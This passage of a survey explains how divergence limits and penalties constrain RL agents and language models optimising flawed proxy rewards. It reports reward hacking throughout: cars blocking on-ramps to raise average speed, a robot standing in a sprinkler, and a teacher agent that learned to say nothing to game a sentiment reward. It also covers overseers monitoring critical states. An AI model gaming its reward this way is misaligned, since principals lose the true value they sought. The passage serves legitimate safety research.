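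Rare disasters can distort these estimates too. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward except that it ignores a one-in-a-million disaster. If 10,000 recorded steps contain no disaster, the measured correlation is exactly 1. The formula then sets the penalty to zero, so the agent can pursue the proxy freely.

### Capping how much likelier anything becomes

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, caps the density ratio by design. It ranks the reference policy's actions by the agent's reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up, say, 1% of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 100 times likelier than under the reference policy. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 100 times the reference policy's, however badly the agent's reward measures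 those costs.

Agent A behaves exactly like such a quantilizer at the critical decision. If the quantilizer's reward ranks the unsafe action first, the top 1% contains all of the 0.001 probability that the reference policy gives to that action, plus 0.009 from the safe one. The quantilizer then takes the unsafe action one time in ten. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on the reference policy's expected cost. A hundredfold increase is tolerable if that cost is one cent, but much less so if it is 1,000.

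*Best-of-n sampling*, a common way to improve a language model's answers without further training, also has a cap. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer can win only if one of the n draws produced it, so its probability rises at most n-fold. Zhang and colleagues prove that for the heavy-tailed rewards they study, the gain in average reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), which rules out the unlimited growth that KL allows.

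The cap on the density ratio has to cover the whole episode. If a policy may make each action 1.1 times likelier, an episode of 100 decisions can become about 13,800 times likelier. Restricting every decision tightly enough to prevent this leaves the policy little room to improve. Qi and colleagues note that limits on the density ratio can also slow the training of language models, because tokens that matter for exploration and reasoning often start out rare.

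The ratio is also difficult to measure where the cap matters most. Qi and colleagues compared the software that generated a model's text with the software that trained the model, using identical parameters in both. Small numerical differences between the two made the density ratio fluctuate widely for low-probability tokens, while total variation stayed stable.

### Staying close to an imitation

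So far the reference policy has been something the principal trusts. For language models, it is usually a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent close to the imitation is also close to the people. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

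Suppose a careful administrator never deletes the only backup, and an imitation deletes it with probability 0.001. The KL divergence from the administrator to the imitation is about 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the administrator, because the agent sometimes deletes the backup and the administrator never does. An agent with a KL divergence of 0.37 from the imitation could delete the backup one time in ten.

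The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. Imitation training reduces the divergence with the person first. This is an average over what the person does, so it only very lightly penalises the imitation for giving small probabilities to things the person never does. The penalty on the agent uses the divergence with the agent first. A cap on the density ratio combines across steps, since the agent's ratio to the person is at most its ratio to the imitation times the imitation's ratio to the person. But the imitation's ratio to the person is infinite whenever the imitation does something the person never would.

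Cohen and colleagues show how an agent could exploit this gap even when the imitator reasons as carefully as possible. Their Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and weights each by how well it fits the data. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, because every extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its starting weight.

Any hypothesis about the person has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, such as the calendar reaching 2030, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight stays lower by a fixed factor that depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and one further number. If these take 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least 2⁻²⁰,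 or about one in a million.

An agent that switches to that behaviour after the event has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9, over its remaining life. The total stays bounded because the imitator soon learns to predict the new behaviour. Averaged over a million later actions, the divergence is at most 0.000014 per action. The theorem shows that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns close to the highest possible reward with a KL divergence that depends on the length of these descriptions and not on how safely the person behaved.

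More data from the person helps very little. It can make simple events familiar, so the agent must wait for a new event that takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A developer therefore can't safely relax the KL limit by much as the data accumulates.

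The result is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and it shows that a policy exists without showing that training would find it. The policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues assume for agents able to interfere with their own rewards. A KL limit smaller than the divergence needed to switch to that policy would also rule it out. The argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt that better prediction alone makes an imitation safe to use as a reference. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with a language model tests part of this reasoning.

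Cohen and colleagues consider total variation worse than KL divergence, even though total variation obeys the triangle inequality. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the agent take a disastrous action one time in ten, even if the reference policy copies the person perfectly and never takes that action. They prove that an agent making the best use of such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its own reward. When that reward is flawed, those are the actions a principal should worry about most. Under any finite KL limit, by contrast, the agent can't take an action that the reference policy would never take.

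As a remedy, they propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one hypothesis predicts braking with probability 0.9 and swerving with 0.1, and another predicts braking with 0.95 and accelerating with 0.05, the imitator brakes with probability 0.9, never swerves or accelerates, and asks for help with the remaining 0.1. As long as the true description of the person is in the set, which can be made very likely, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second.

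The requests for help become rarer over time, but someone has to be available to answer them. The agent may also be unable to use good strategies that the person would never have tried. Nobody yet knows how to compute a workable approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. They are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility.

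## Experiments that change a few decisions, or many

A bound has to hold in the worst possible task, so it doesn't show how often a small difference between policies matters in an ordinary one. Experimenters have studied this by changing selected decisions and measuring the effect on the score. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models and found that changing fewer than 4% of the tokens in a model's answers could triple its accuracy on a mathematics exam.

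### Swapping tokens between two models

The team, at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions of it trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is right. One version used the training method DAPO and the other used SimpleRL, which constrains changes to the model more tightly.

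The trained models answered each problem in AIME 2024, an American math competition, 32 times. At every token, the researchers compared the trained and base models' next-token probabilities using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is the same whichever distribution comes first and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For the fair coin and the 60/40 coin from earlier, it is about 0.005.

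The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions under SimpleRL and at more than 83% under DAPO. If we count those positions as zero, the average for SimpleRL can't exceed 0.014, even if the divergence was at its maximum everywhere else. Yet accuracy rose from 8.2% to 25.5% under SimpleRL and to 44.8% under DAPO.

To test whether the few divergent positions caused the gain, the researchers had one model write the answer, except that the other model chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. When the base model wrote and the SimpleRL model supplied tokens on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 74% of the time. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the trained model wrote and the base model supplied tokens.

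| Training method and exam | Trained model's tokens put into base answers | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
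| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.47%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.89%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

The counts are averages per answer, and they leave out cases where both models picked the same token. In the first row, for example, the trained model chose 75 tokens per answer, but only 38 differed from the base model's choice.

The reverse swaps are the closest match to a misaligned agent. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the principal and a wrong one 0, and the SimpleRL model is the reference policy. An agent that copies this model except for 29 tokens per answer loses about 0.17 per problem on AIME 2024, which is two thirds of the reference policy's value.

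The researchers also varied the number of swaps. With a limit of ten, the second model supplied tokens at the first ten divergent positions, and the first model then finished the answer alone. Raising the limit to eleven measures the effect of one more swap, with the first model making every later decision. The proof of the performance difference lemma uses the same comparison at each step. Accuracy changed gradually in both directions as the limit rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The gain from training was spread over many tokens, unlike the loss in the example of 100 decisions, which came entirely from one decision.

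### What the swaps say about divergence

Meng and colleagues found the decisive tokens by looking for high divergence, so their result supports measuring divergence at each position rather than averaging it over positions. But even the average would have ranked the two training methods correctly, since DAPO changed both the token probabilities and the accuracy more than SimpleRL did.

It is less clear that high divergence separates important disagreements from unimportant ones. As a control, the researchers swapped tokens at random positions, and accuracy improved only slowly. But the two models agree closely at most positions, so most random swaps would change nothing. A better control would compare large disagreements with an equal number of small ones. The divergence thresholds also ranged from 0.002 to 0.1 across the experiments, which included a model from another company, Mistral, so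 a principal with a new pair of models wouldn't know in advance what level to look for.

Another of their experiments is inconclusive about whether divergence marks the tokens that matter. They trained a smaller model with extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities had recently moved most, and its average accuracy on three exams rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving relatively more weight to those whose probabilities had moved least raised it to 44.9%, nearly the same.

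No useful bound guarantees that the mixed model recovers the trained model's accuracy either. Meng and colleagues prove that if the threshold applies to the KL divergence at each token, the KL divergence between the mixed model's answers and those of the model supplying the replacements is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens not replaced. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such tokens, the bound is 27, far too large to limit the difference in accuracy. In practice, most of those tokens had a divergence well below the threshold.

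The individual swaps were fairly ordinary. Where the two models diverged noticeably, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Many of the base model's substitutes looked as reasonable to a human reader as the tokens they replaced, but the answers still went wrong. How much a word mattered also depended on where it appeared. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although the models agreed on it almost everywhere else.

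*Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed far more of the token probabilities than DAPO did, and by larger amounts. This could have provided the opposite case, but Meng and colleagues report no accuracy for the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell whether the additional changes affected its answers.

The stakes were also low, because any wrong answer to a mathematics problem loses the same one point. The experiments show that a few tokens can decide whether an answer succeeds, but they don't measure how much harm a few tokens could do when an agent acts in the world.

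### Which disagreements change the argument

Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, tested whether each disagreement between two models matters, rather than assuming that the large ones do. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. On AIME problems, the two gave different final answers 45% of the time.

The researchers checked whether the smaller model would have chosen the same next token at each point in the larger model's answers. When it wouldn't, they had the larger model finish the sentence twice, once from each model's token. A third model judged whether the different token changed the sentence's meaning, logic or conclusion. Writing "let us" instead of "let's" changes none of these, but writing a wrong number does. This procedure is close to measuring an action value with the larger model as the reference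 policy, except that the judge sees only one sentence.

The smaller model's output differed from the larger model's on 10.8% of 7.6 million tokens, and the difference changed the reasoning on 4.9% of all tokens. By this test, more than half of the differences were harmless. The share of tokens that differed ranged from 6.8% in mathematics to 20.2% in question answering, but the share of differences that were harmless stayed between 52% and 58%.

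Fu and colleagues then left the smaller model's harmless differences in place and had the larger model correct only the tokens that changed the reasoning. The combination solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the larger model had solved. Judging every sentence this way is slow, so they also trained a small network to predict which tokens needed correction. With this network, the larger model wrote 12.9% of the tokens, and accuracy was 4.6 times that of the smaller model alone.

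These results are in slight tension with the observation that reasonable-looking substitutes can derail an answer. A judge who reads one sentence can't see a difference that matters only several paragraphs later. The 16 successes suggest that such delayed effects were too rare to ruin the method. But 17 problems is a small sample, and Fu and colleagues used different models, which always wrote their most probable token.

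### Changing most decisions and keeping the score

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues went further and replaced most of a game-playing agent's decisions with a simple default, which was to repeat the previous action.

Pouget and colleagues first had to find out which decisions the agent could do without. They borrowed a method from software testing, where engineers run a program many times and suspect the lines that are executed more often in failed runs than in successful ones. They ran the agent many times, each time substituting the default action in a different random set of states, and recorded whether it reached a target score. A state ranked highly if runs tended to succeed when the agent made its own choice there and to fail when the default replaced it. The method needs no access to the agent's internal values.

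The agent then made its own choices only in the top-ranked states, with the number of these states reduced as far as possible while it kept at least 90% of its original score. In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, the agent needed to make its own choice in only 31% of states, compared with 65% when the states were ranked at random. In the game Breakout, 10% of states were enough.

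These percentages overstate how much of the agent's behaviour was dispensable, because an agent visits some states far more often than others:

| Task | States where the agent chose | Steps where the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 99% |

In Space Invaders, the default replaced the agent in 70% of states but in only 7% of steps. The method reached 90% of the original score in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those 17 the agent still made its own choice in more than 80% of steps. The share of states also depends on how the researchers grouped similar screens. When they described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle instead of by a blurred image, the agent needed to make its own choice in 40% of states and 41% of steps.

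CartPole is still a good real example of Agent B, the harmless agent that made different routine choices. The default replaced the agent's choice in 78% of steps, and the score fell by at most a tenth. The action must have changed in fewer steps than that, since the agent would sometimes have repeated its previous action anyway. In many of the other games, Pouget and colleagues could remove very few of the choices that the agent regularly made, which is evidence against the idea that most decisions never matter.

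Agents can also change their choices in this way during training, without anyone intervening. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two widely used Atari agents that estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate. For these agents, the total variation between two policies in a state is 1 if the top action has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so the average over states is the share of states where the agent's choice has changed.

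A single training update changed the top action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent trained for ten million updates changes its top action about a million times in the average state.

Much of this churn had no visible effect on the score. In Pong, one agent reached arguably perfect play, yet each update still changed its choice of action in about 5% of states. Schaul and colleagues explain this with the *null space* of a policy, their term for the set of all policies with the same value in every state. This set can be very large. For example, pressing a direction may do nothing while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up.

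Churn was about as high in games where few buttons do the same thing as in games where many do, and most changes were between actions with different effects, so duplicate buttons were not the main reason for it. A training method that widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions reduced churn considerably. This suggests that the agents mostly switched between actions they rated almost equally, though it doesn't prove that the true values were close. The researchers inferred from the steady score that the changes were harmless and didn't measure how much value each one lost.

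The churn also helped the agent learn, because the constant changes led it to try different things and gave it more varied experience. In most games, the agent's performance collapsed if it neither churned while playing nor took occasional random actions.

### Measuring how critical a state is

Replacing decisions one at a time is slow, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to find critical decisions, where the available actions differ greatly in value. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia et al., 2018) describes a car on an empty motorway, where it hardly matters whether the driver speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side. But if a vehicle ahead brakes hard, the decision becomes critical because only one action will do.

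Huang and colleagues use two tests for critical states. Under the first, a state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. Under the second, a state is critical if the policy has low *entropy* there, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A low-entropy policy puts most of its probability on a few actions, presumably because the others are worse. This test works only if the agent has a reason to act randomly when the choice is unimportant. An agent that always takes its top action has zero entropy everywhere, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a bonus for randomness.

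A third measure is the gap in value between the best and worst actions. If this gap is computed from the reference policy's action values, then by the performance difference lemma, the value lost at a decision is at most the gap times the total variation distance between the two policies at that decision.

The choice between these gaps matters when only a few of the actions are dangerous. Take two states with ten actions each:

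| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| One action loses 1,000, nine lose nothing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Nine actions lose 200, one loses nothing | 200 | 180 |

If the agent's mistakes are random, the second state is more dangerous, because a random action there loses 180 on average. But a misaligned agent may have a reason to choose the worst action, and then the first state is five times as dangerous. A principal who suspects misalignment is therefore safer judging a state by the gap in value between its best and worst actions.

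Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody had established how accurate such quick measures are, because there was no standard to compare them with. They propose *true criticality* as that standard. It is the expected loss of reward if the agent takes random actions for the next n steps and then returns to its own policy. In the example of 100 decisions, one random action reduces the reference policy's expected reward by 499 at the critical decision and by nothing at the others. The choice of n matters because an agent may be able to recover from one bad move but not from ten in a row.

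To estimate true criticality, they replayed the same moment of a game many times with different random actions. This requires a simulator that can return to a saved moment, or at least one that replays exactly. It is also too slow to use while an agent is working, so they used it to calibrate a faster measure. For each value of that measure, they calculated a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent could take before the expected loss was likely to exceed a chosen limit.

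In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses came in the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins. An overseer who watched only those moments could have prevented those losses, if they had known what to do. That is about nine times as many as they could have prevented by watching a random 5% of moments, even though the quick measure of safety margins was not very accurate. The other 53% came at moments that the measure had rated as safer.

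### When the estimates are wrong

Quick measures of criticality rely on estimates of each action's value or of how strongly the agent prefers it, and both kinds of estimate can be misleading.

Noise in the value estimates makes harmless states look critical. Suppose a state has 18 equally good actions, the number in the full Atari set, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The true gap between the best and worst actions is zero, but the estimated gap will be about 36 on average, because it is the difference between the largest and smallest errors. With only two actions, it would be about 11. States with more actions therefore tend to look more critical, even when the true gap is the same.

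The opposite error, underestimating a loss, is worse. A network trained on few examples of an unsafe action might estimate its loss at 10 instead of 1,000. An overseer who ranked states by their estimated gaps would then check the harmless state with 18 actions before the one where a disaster is possible. Grushin and colleagues note that earlier evaluations tended to miss this error. The usual test was to disrupt the agent at the moments a measure had flagged and see how far its score fell. This test catches false alarms, but a measure can pass it and still miss most of the dangerous moments.

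Measures based on the agent's preferences have a different weakness, as the two agents in the example of 100 decisions show. Someone who looked for low entropy in these agents would flag B's harmless habits before A's dangerous choice. Agent B splits 99/1 between two equally good actions, so its entropy is 0.056 at every routine decision. Agent A takes the unsafe action one time in ten at the critical decision, so its entropy there is 0.33. Low entropy does identify the critical decision in the reference policy, where entropy is 0.008 at that decision and 0.69 at each routine one.

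Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem. An agent that gets a bonus for randomness can sometimes collect it without acting randomly. For instance, if the simulator cuts off extreme actions at a limit, the agent can vary its output beyond that limit with no effect. For this reason, they found the test based on action values more reliable.

Even accurate value estimates usually measure the proxy reward, because they come from the agent's own training. If that reward leaves out something the principal cares about, the estimates will show no gap in the states where the omission matters. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that treats red lights and occupied crossings as critical, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road elsewhere. They suggest showing people the states an agent considers critical, so that people can spot mistakes before relying on the agent.

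People may not notice when a list of critical states leaves out an important one. Huang and colleagues ran a study with 72 participants, some of whom were shown a Pong player's critical states with different kinds of mistakes. Trust fell sharply when the player made a wrong move in a state it had correctly identified as critical. When an important state was missing from the list, participants trusted the player about as much as when the list was correct.

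Even a correct list of critical states may not be enough to compare two policies. Pouget and colleagues ranked the states in CartPole according to a good policy and found that, in the top 10% of them, a poor policy chose the same action as the good one 80% of the time. They suggest that policies learn the right actions for the most important states first, so the remaining difference in performance comes mostly from lower-ranked states. That is plausible in CartPole, where many small errors can add up and make the pole fall. But CartPole has only two actions, so even two random policies would agree half the time, and the disagreements in the top-ranked states could also explain much of the difference in performance. Replacing the poor policy's actions in those states with the good policy's, as in the token swaps, would show which explanation is right.

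## Experiments that hold an agent close to a trusted policy

The experiments above changed the decisions of policies that had finished training. Developers more often penalise a policy's distance from a trusted policy during training, hoping that this will also protect the true reward. Such penalties can prevent the worst outcomes, but some do so only by making the agent behave like the trusted policy, with no improvement over it.

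### Five tasks with flawed rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five tasks where an agent trained on the proxy reward alone gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. An agent trained only on the proxy uses its cars to block the on-ramps of a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moves freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown based on test results, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The insulin task, described earlier, has the patient's health as its true reward and a proxy that favours cheap treatment. In the chatbot task, the proxy is a small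 reward model, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward. In the last task, a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

Each task has its own reference policy, such as a standard model of human driving in the traffic task. The researchers penalised the divergence between either action probabilities or occupancy measures, and used both KL and chi-squared for each. They tried a range of penalty weights and trained five agents per weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight (higher is better).

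| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL between occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
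| Proxy, chi-squared between occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

(The occupancies here cover both states and actions. The chatbot has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of distance are equal for text.)

In the insulin task, training without a penalty loses about 526,000 compared with the reference policy. The KL penalty on actions cuts this loss to 800, which is well within the variation between the five agents. But a heavy enough penalty on any distance will hold an agent at the reference policy, and a principal could do as well by not training the agent at all. The chi-squared penalty on occupancies gains 25,000 over the reference, or 86% of what training on the true reward gains. The pandemic task shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, where both occupancy penalties but neither action penalty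 improve on the reference by more than the variation between agents.

In the traffic task, though, the KL penalty on actions achieves 70% of the possible improvement, plausibly because the harmful behaviour requires very unusual actions. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp and stay there, so an agent that blocks a ramp must repeatedly take unlikely actions, each of which adds to the penalty. The harmful insulin policy only has to give slightly less insulin than usual, because the damage accumulates over many doses. If this explanation is right, action penalties work only against exploits that require unusual actions, but two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

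A principal who keeps an agent close to a mediocre reference policy also gives up a lot of possible improvement. In the pandemic task, the most successful penalty was on the KL divergence between states alone, and it reached a true reward of −10.24. Its improvement over the reference policy was only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

The results probably overstate how well the penalties work, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best weight for each one. A principal who had the true reward could simply train the agent on it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which would make it safer to choose a weight without the true reward. But even with the best weight, a penalty could fail. In the traffic task, the penalty on the KL between states had a good median, −1.34, but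 a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five agents, roughly what would result if four agents did well and the fifth failed completely.

The chatbot results also call for caution because the advantage of chi-squared over KL, 0.13, is smaller than the variation between the agents trained with KL. The "true" reward is itself another model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an agent on it because they had found that agents could exploit it too.

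### When no penalty weight is right

A penalty weight large enough to stop an agent from cheating may also stop it from improving. Opryshko and colleagues studied this with the test described earlier, in which a suitable weight must rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy that cheats. In each run, they estimated the occupancies of the three finished policies from 1,000 episodes each and calculated which weights, if any, would rank them correctly. They did not train any agent with the penalty.

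Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy return is 10 for the safe policy, 12 for the honest one and 30 for the cheating one, and that the honest policy is at distance 1 from the safe one. The honest policy scores higher than the safe one only if the weight on distance is below 2. If the cheating policy is at distance D, the honest policy scores higher than it only if the weight is above 18/(D − 1). Both conditions can hold only if D is greater than 10.

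The 10 comes from the ratio of the two proxy gains, 20 and 2. In general, a suitable weight exists only if cheating earns less proxy reward per unit of distance than honest improvement does, which is not guaranteed. The rocks in Rocks and Diamonds earn so much proxy reward that the cheating policy would have to be far more distant than the honest one for any penalty to rule out the first and still allow the second.

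The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned each policy's learned action values into probabilities in two ways. One gives every action a probability that rises smoothly with its value (a *softmax*). The other chooses the highest-valued action 95% of the time and a random action the other 5%.

| Action probabilities | Occupancy distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
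|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action, 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but it can earn more proxy reward by repeatedly pressing a special cell in a way that moves the box down. A suitable weight existed in none of the runs under the softmax and in up to 60% of the runs under the other rule, even though both rules started from the same learned values. The suitable weight could differ from run to run, so no single weight necessarily worked in 60% of them.

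The tomato results seem to contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose chi-squared penalty on occupancies did better than training on the true reward. The two teams used different reference policies and somewhat different versions of the task. The tomato test also ranked three finished policies, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues trained with the penalty. Training can find a fourth policy that keeps most of the honest improvement while staying closer to the reference. A failed ranking therefore doesn't prove that training with the penalty would fail, though it does mean the penalised score can't be trusted to pick the best of several candidate policies.

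Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing a model of the reward instead of constraining the policy. They trained the reward model on data that contained no cheating, then let the agent's behaviour change without restriction. The resulting agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, which included three simulated robots. The method failed where the frozen reward model contained errors, and in Absent Supervisor the agent learned to cheat.

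### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues set a fixed limit on the distance instead of a penalty. Their agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the language model Mixtral writes the student's. After each of the student's replies, another model scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and this score is the agent's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens. For the reference policy, Mixtral also writes the teacher's lines.

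They first tried a fixed penalty on each token's KL divergence, as developers usually do, but couldn't find a weight that worked. With a light penalty, the agent eventually found a strategy whose reward outweighed it, while with a heavy penalty the agent never learned anything. They therefore designed the agent's network so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20.

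With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With a budget of 10, it moved towards silence but could not make every reply empty.

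The agent used much of its KL budget to establish the silence in the first few replies, and very little to stay silent after that. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so an agent that continues the pattern hardly differs from Mixtral. If the reference follows a pattern with probability p, an agent that always follows that pattern and otherwise copies the reference has a KL divergence of ln(1/p). A budget of 10 is enough for any pattern that Mixtral would produce in one conversation out of about 22,000.

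Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from the people in Mixtral's training data than it is from Mixtral. Their theory describes this kind of gap between an imitator and the people it imitates.

GPT-3.5 judged the results by comparing pairs of transcripts. It chose Mixtral's own teacher over the agent with a budget of 10 in 85% of comparisons, and over the agent with a budget of 20 in 89%. It chose the agent with a budget of 10 over the one with a budget of 20 in 82%. Total KL therefore ranked the three policies correctly, with worse teaching at greater distances.

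The average KL per token would have been misleading. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the same total KL budgets, the permitted average fell by half. Yet empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 and became more frequent with a budget of 20, because the agent had more time left after it started giving them. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

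A silent teacher is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, and a language model judged the quality. The researchers also discarded one of their four agents with a budget of 10 because it had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can turn an imitation towards simple behaviour within a limited KL budget, but it does not test their claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

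### True reward against KL

The teacher experiment compared only three distances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already traced the whole curve of true reward against KL for language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy chooses among n answers.

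In both cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gain in true reward well:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, where the KL is about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the KL is about 10.

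Because the true reward rises and then falls as the KL grows, most gains occur at two different distances. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, best-of-n gains 0.4 at a KL of 0.25 and again at a KL of 4. The gain is largest at a KL of about 1.6, roughly the best of 12 answers, and returns to zero at 6.25, roughly the best of 1,400. A principal who knows α and β can calculate the true reward from the KL, but one who knows only that the KL is 4 can't tell whether further optimisation would help or hurt.

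Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to start lowering it, so at the same KL, best-of-n could be past its peak while reinforcement learning was still improving. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy as changed by earlier steps, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

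They also point out that a change can increase the KL without affecting either reward, as Agent B's different routine choices did in the example of 100 decisions. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially at a low KL. They conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing how far different methods have optimised a policy. When they plotted the true reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

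Within reinforcement learning, by contrast, KL was a very good guide to true reward. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL. When the researchers varied the weight of a KL penalty, the true reward depended only on the KL the policy reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but not the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

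*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fit the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. Even a modest change to one method, adding a correction for answer length to the training objective, changed how often the model's answers won at a given KL.

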